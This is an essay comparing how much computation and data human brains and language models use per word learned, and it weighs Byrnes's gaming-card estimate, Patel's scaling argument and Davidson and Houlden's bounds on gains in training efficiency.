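By age 20, a literate person has heard or read 530 million tokens. If their brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, it has done about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per token. Llama 3.1 used about 2.4 × 10¹² per token in training, 500 times fewer. But the brain also has to see, move and keep the body alive. If it uses a tenth of its computation for language, the ratio falls to 50. With the same share and Carlsmith's low estimate of the brain's computation, the brain would do half as much per token as the model.

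The brain may therefore process each word far more than a model does, even the first time it hears it. Replay in sleep would add only a few percent at the ripple rates found in patients. A network with 100 trillion parameters would need 6 × 10¹⁴ operations to train on a token once, so much of the difference could come from size alone. This makes it hard to separate network size from repeated processing as explanations.

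Extra computation alone doesn't save much data. In the experiments that gave language models far more computation on a fixed text, it reduced the data needed by a factor of 5 to 13. If a brain does 50 or 500 times more computation per word and thereby needs several thousand times less data, it must use that computation better than those methods do.

### Hardware that makes saving data affordable

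Memory may be a bigger obstacle to imitating a brain than arithmetic. Carlsmith cites Eugene Izhikevich's brain simulation, which would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synapses. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the wiring at every time step. A network with 100 trillion parameters would take up 200 terabytes. That would fill about 180 typical frontier-model servers, each with eight chips that have about 1.1 terabytes of fast memory between them.

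A computer also has to move each parameter from memory to the part of the chip that does the arithmetic, whereas a synapse stores its strength where the brain uses it. Brains could therefore evolve more connections with only a modest increase in energy use, while a developer who adds parameters has to buy more memory and the hardware to move data in and out of it.

Sleep lets the brain reprocess experience with little extra energy for a similar reason. The sleeping brain still uses most of the energy it uses when awake but can't gather much new experience, so going over the day's events takes little away from new learning. A developer's chips can process new text around the clock, so repeating old text takes time away from new text. The LessWrong reply to Byrnes adds that lifespan limits how much an animal can experience, while developers have had plenty of text. Using extra energy to learn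 from less data could therefore give animals an evolutionary advantage, while developers mostly had no reason to do the same.

The brain's hardware may thus explain why it has a data-saving algorithm. An algorithm that needs a huge network and many idle hours would suit an animal but waste money in a data centre. If engineers copied the brain's algorithm onto chips and it learned from as little data as a person does, the data savings would be due to the algorithm, though the brain's hardware would still be what made it practical for an animal to run.

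### Three readings of the gap

Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve, because even unlimited size would cut a model's need for data only about tenfold. That limit is good evidence that enlarging today's models won't close the gap. But a scaling curve depends on the whole training method, including the data, the objective, the starting point and the computation per token. A difference in any of these could put people on a different curve, so Patel's conclusion doesn't show that the brain's learning rule is responsible.

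He argues that models have improved mainly through better data, because open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Rivals can copy data by querying a public model, he says, but they can't copy training tricks that way. However, researchers publish many of their methods and take unpublished ones with them when they change jobs, so a short lag doesn't show that algorithms matter little.

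Byrnes guesses that a machine could learn as well and as fast as a person on roughly one consumer gaming card, even from scratch. He starts from the brain's computation, and says its sample efficiency isn't his main reason. He estimates that 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ pulses cross the brain's synapses each second, and counts each as one operation. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, does about 8 × 10¹³ operations a second, which is within that range.

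Byrnes then lowers the brain figure by perhaps a factor of 100, because engineers who understood the brain's algorithm wouldn't need to simulate its neurons. He compares this to the Super Nintendo, a 1990 game console. Imitating it perfectly took a computer with a clock speed a thousand times higher, but ordinary computers of the 1990s could run its games well enough. Byrnes doesn't justify the factor of 100, and his estimate depends heavily on it. If the brain does 10¹⁴ operations a second, one card would need about 38 years to do a 32-year-old's learning, but less than five months with the reduction.

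Memory is the other difficulty. One critic calculated that simulating every synapse would take about a hundred cards, because each can read only about a trillion bytes a second from memory. Byrnes replies that a program needn't copy the synapses. He estimates that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information, which would fit on one card. Neither the memory estimate nor the computation estimate depends on the data gap. A missing algorithm could save data and still need a data centre, so the gap supports his claim that an algorithm is missing much more than his claim that it would run on a gaming card. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the EA Forum, also thinks that current methods lack something fundamental, but concludes that human-level AI is far away.

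The LessWrong reply attributes most of the gap to known mechanisms: earlier knowledge, sensory data, network size, learned simulators and reuse of data. Its author expects the remaining pieces to resemble existing methods and to need more computation. He thinks training a human-level system will take at least a thousand times the computing power of the best consumer card, though running it might take only one card. A gaming card does about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations in a year, so his prediction implies at least 2.6 × 10²⁴, slightly above the central estimate for a human lifetime. With the factor of 100, Byrnes's figure for a lifetime is about 10²¹. The two start from the same gap in data but disagree about computation by a factor of thousands.

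The reply makes a strong case that each mechanism exists, but it doesn't estimate whether their combined effect covers the gap. For language, reusing text has reduced the data needed by at most about 16-fold, and the gap is in the thousands. The author also acknowledges an exception to the claim that saving data requires more computation. Warming up a model on grid patterns worked better than warming it up on ten times as many tokens of web text, so a better choice of warm-up data saved both data and computation.

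### Human learning as a bound on progress

Some researchers use the human figures to estimate how much more efficient AI training could become. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, consider a future AI that can do all of an AI company's research. They assume that training it takes 10²⁸ operations, compared with 10²⁴ for a human lifetime, and that it is as useful as a person for each operation it performs. On those assumptions, training is 10,000 times less compute-efficient than human learning. They widen this estimate to a range of 100 to a million times.

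They don't treat the brain as the limit, and they list ways in which a machine could improve on it.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Factor |
|---|---|
| Enough data for a network of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 |
| More time on relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 |
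| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 |
| Better communication between copies | 3 to 10 |

Multiplied together, these gains come to between about 10⁴ and 10¹⁴. Davidson and Houlden lower the top of the range to 10¹⁰ because some gains may overlap. Including the gap between AI training and human learning gives a total possible improvement of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶. The earlier estimate by Davidson and colleagues was 10⁹ to 10¹⁷, partly because it assumed a training run of 10²⁹ operations. The training runs in both estimates are assumed, not measured.

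The largest factor in the table comes from applying the Chinchilla formula to a brain, which has far more synapses than the formula would recommend for its experience. Following the formula would mean training a smaller network on more data, which would save computation but make the learner less sample-efficient. The formula is also unreliable so far outside the data it was fitted to.

A 2026 article from Forethought, the research organisation that published both estimates, applies the human comparison to data. Its author argues that human-level sample efficiency is algorithmically possible because people achieve it, but he is unsure whether training from scratch will reach that level. He also says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language models has improved. He expects learning from prompts, generated data or a new method to help if ordinary training doesn't.

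Humans prove that a physical system can learn from so little data, but that system has about 100 trillion synapses, an inherited starting point and memory stored where the brain computes. Showing that software alone could do the same on chips would require knowing how much each of these contributes. The article's best argument for an algorithm is that human learning evolved among hunters on the savanna and also works for string theory. A general way of learning could serve both hunters and physicists, whereas inherited facts about hunting would be of little use to a physicist.
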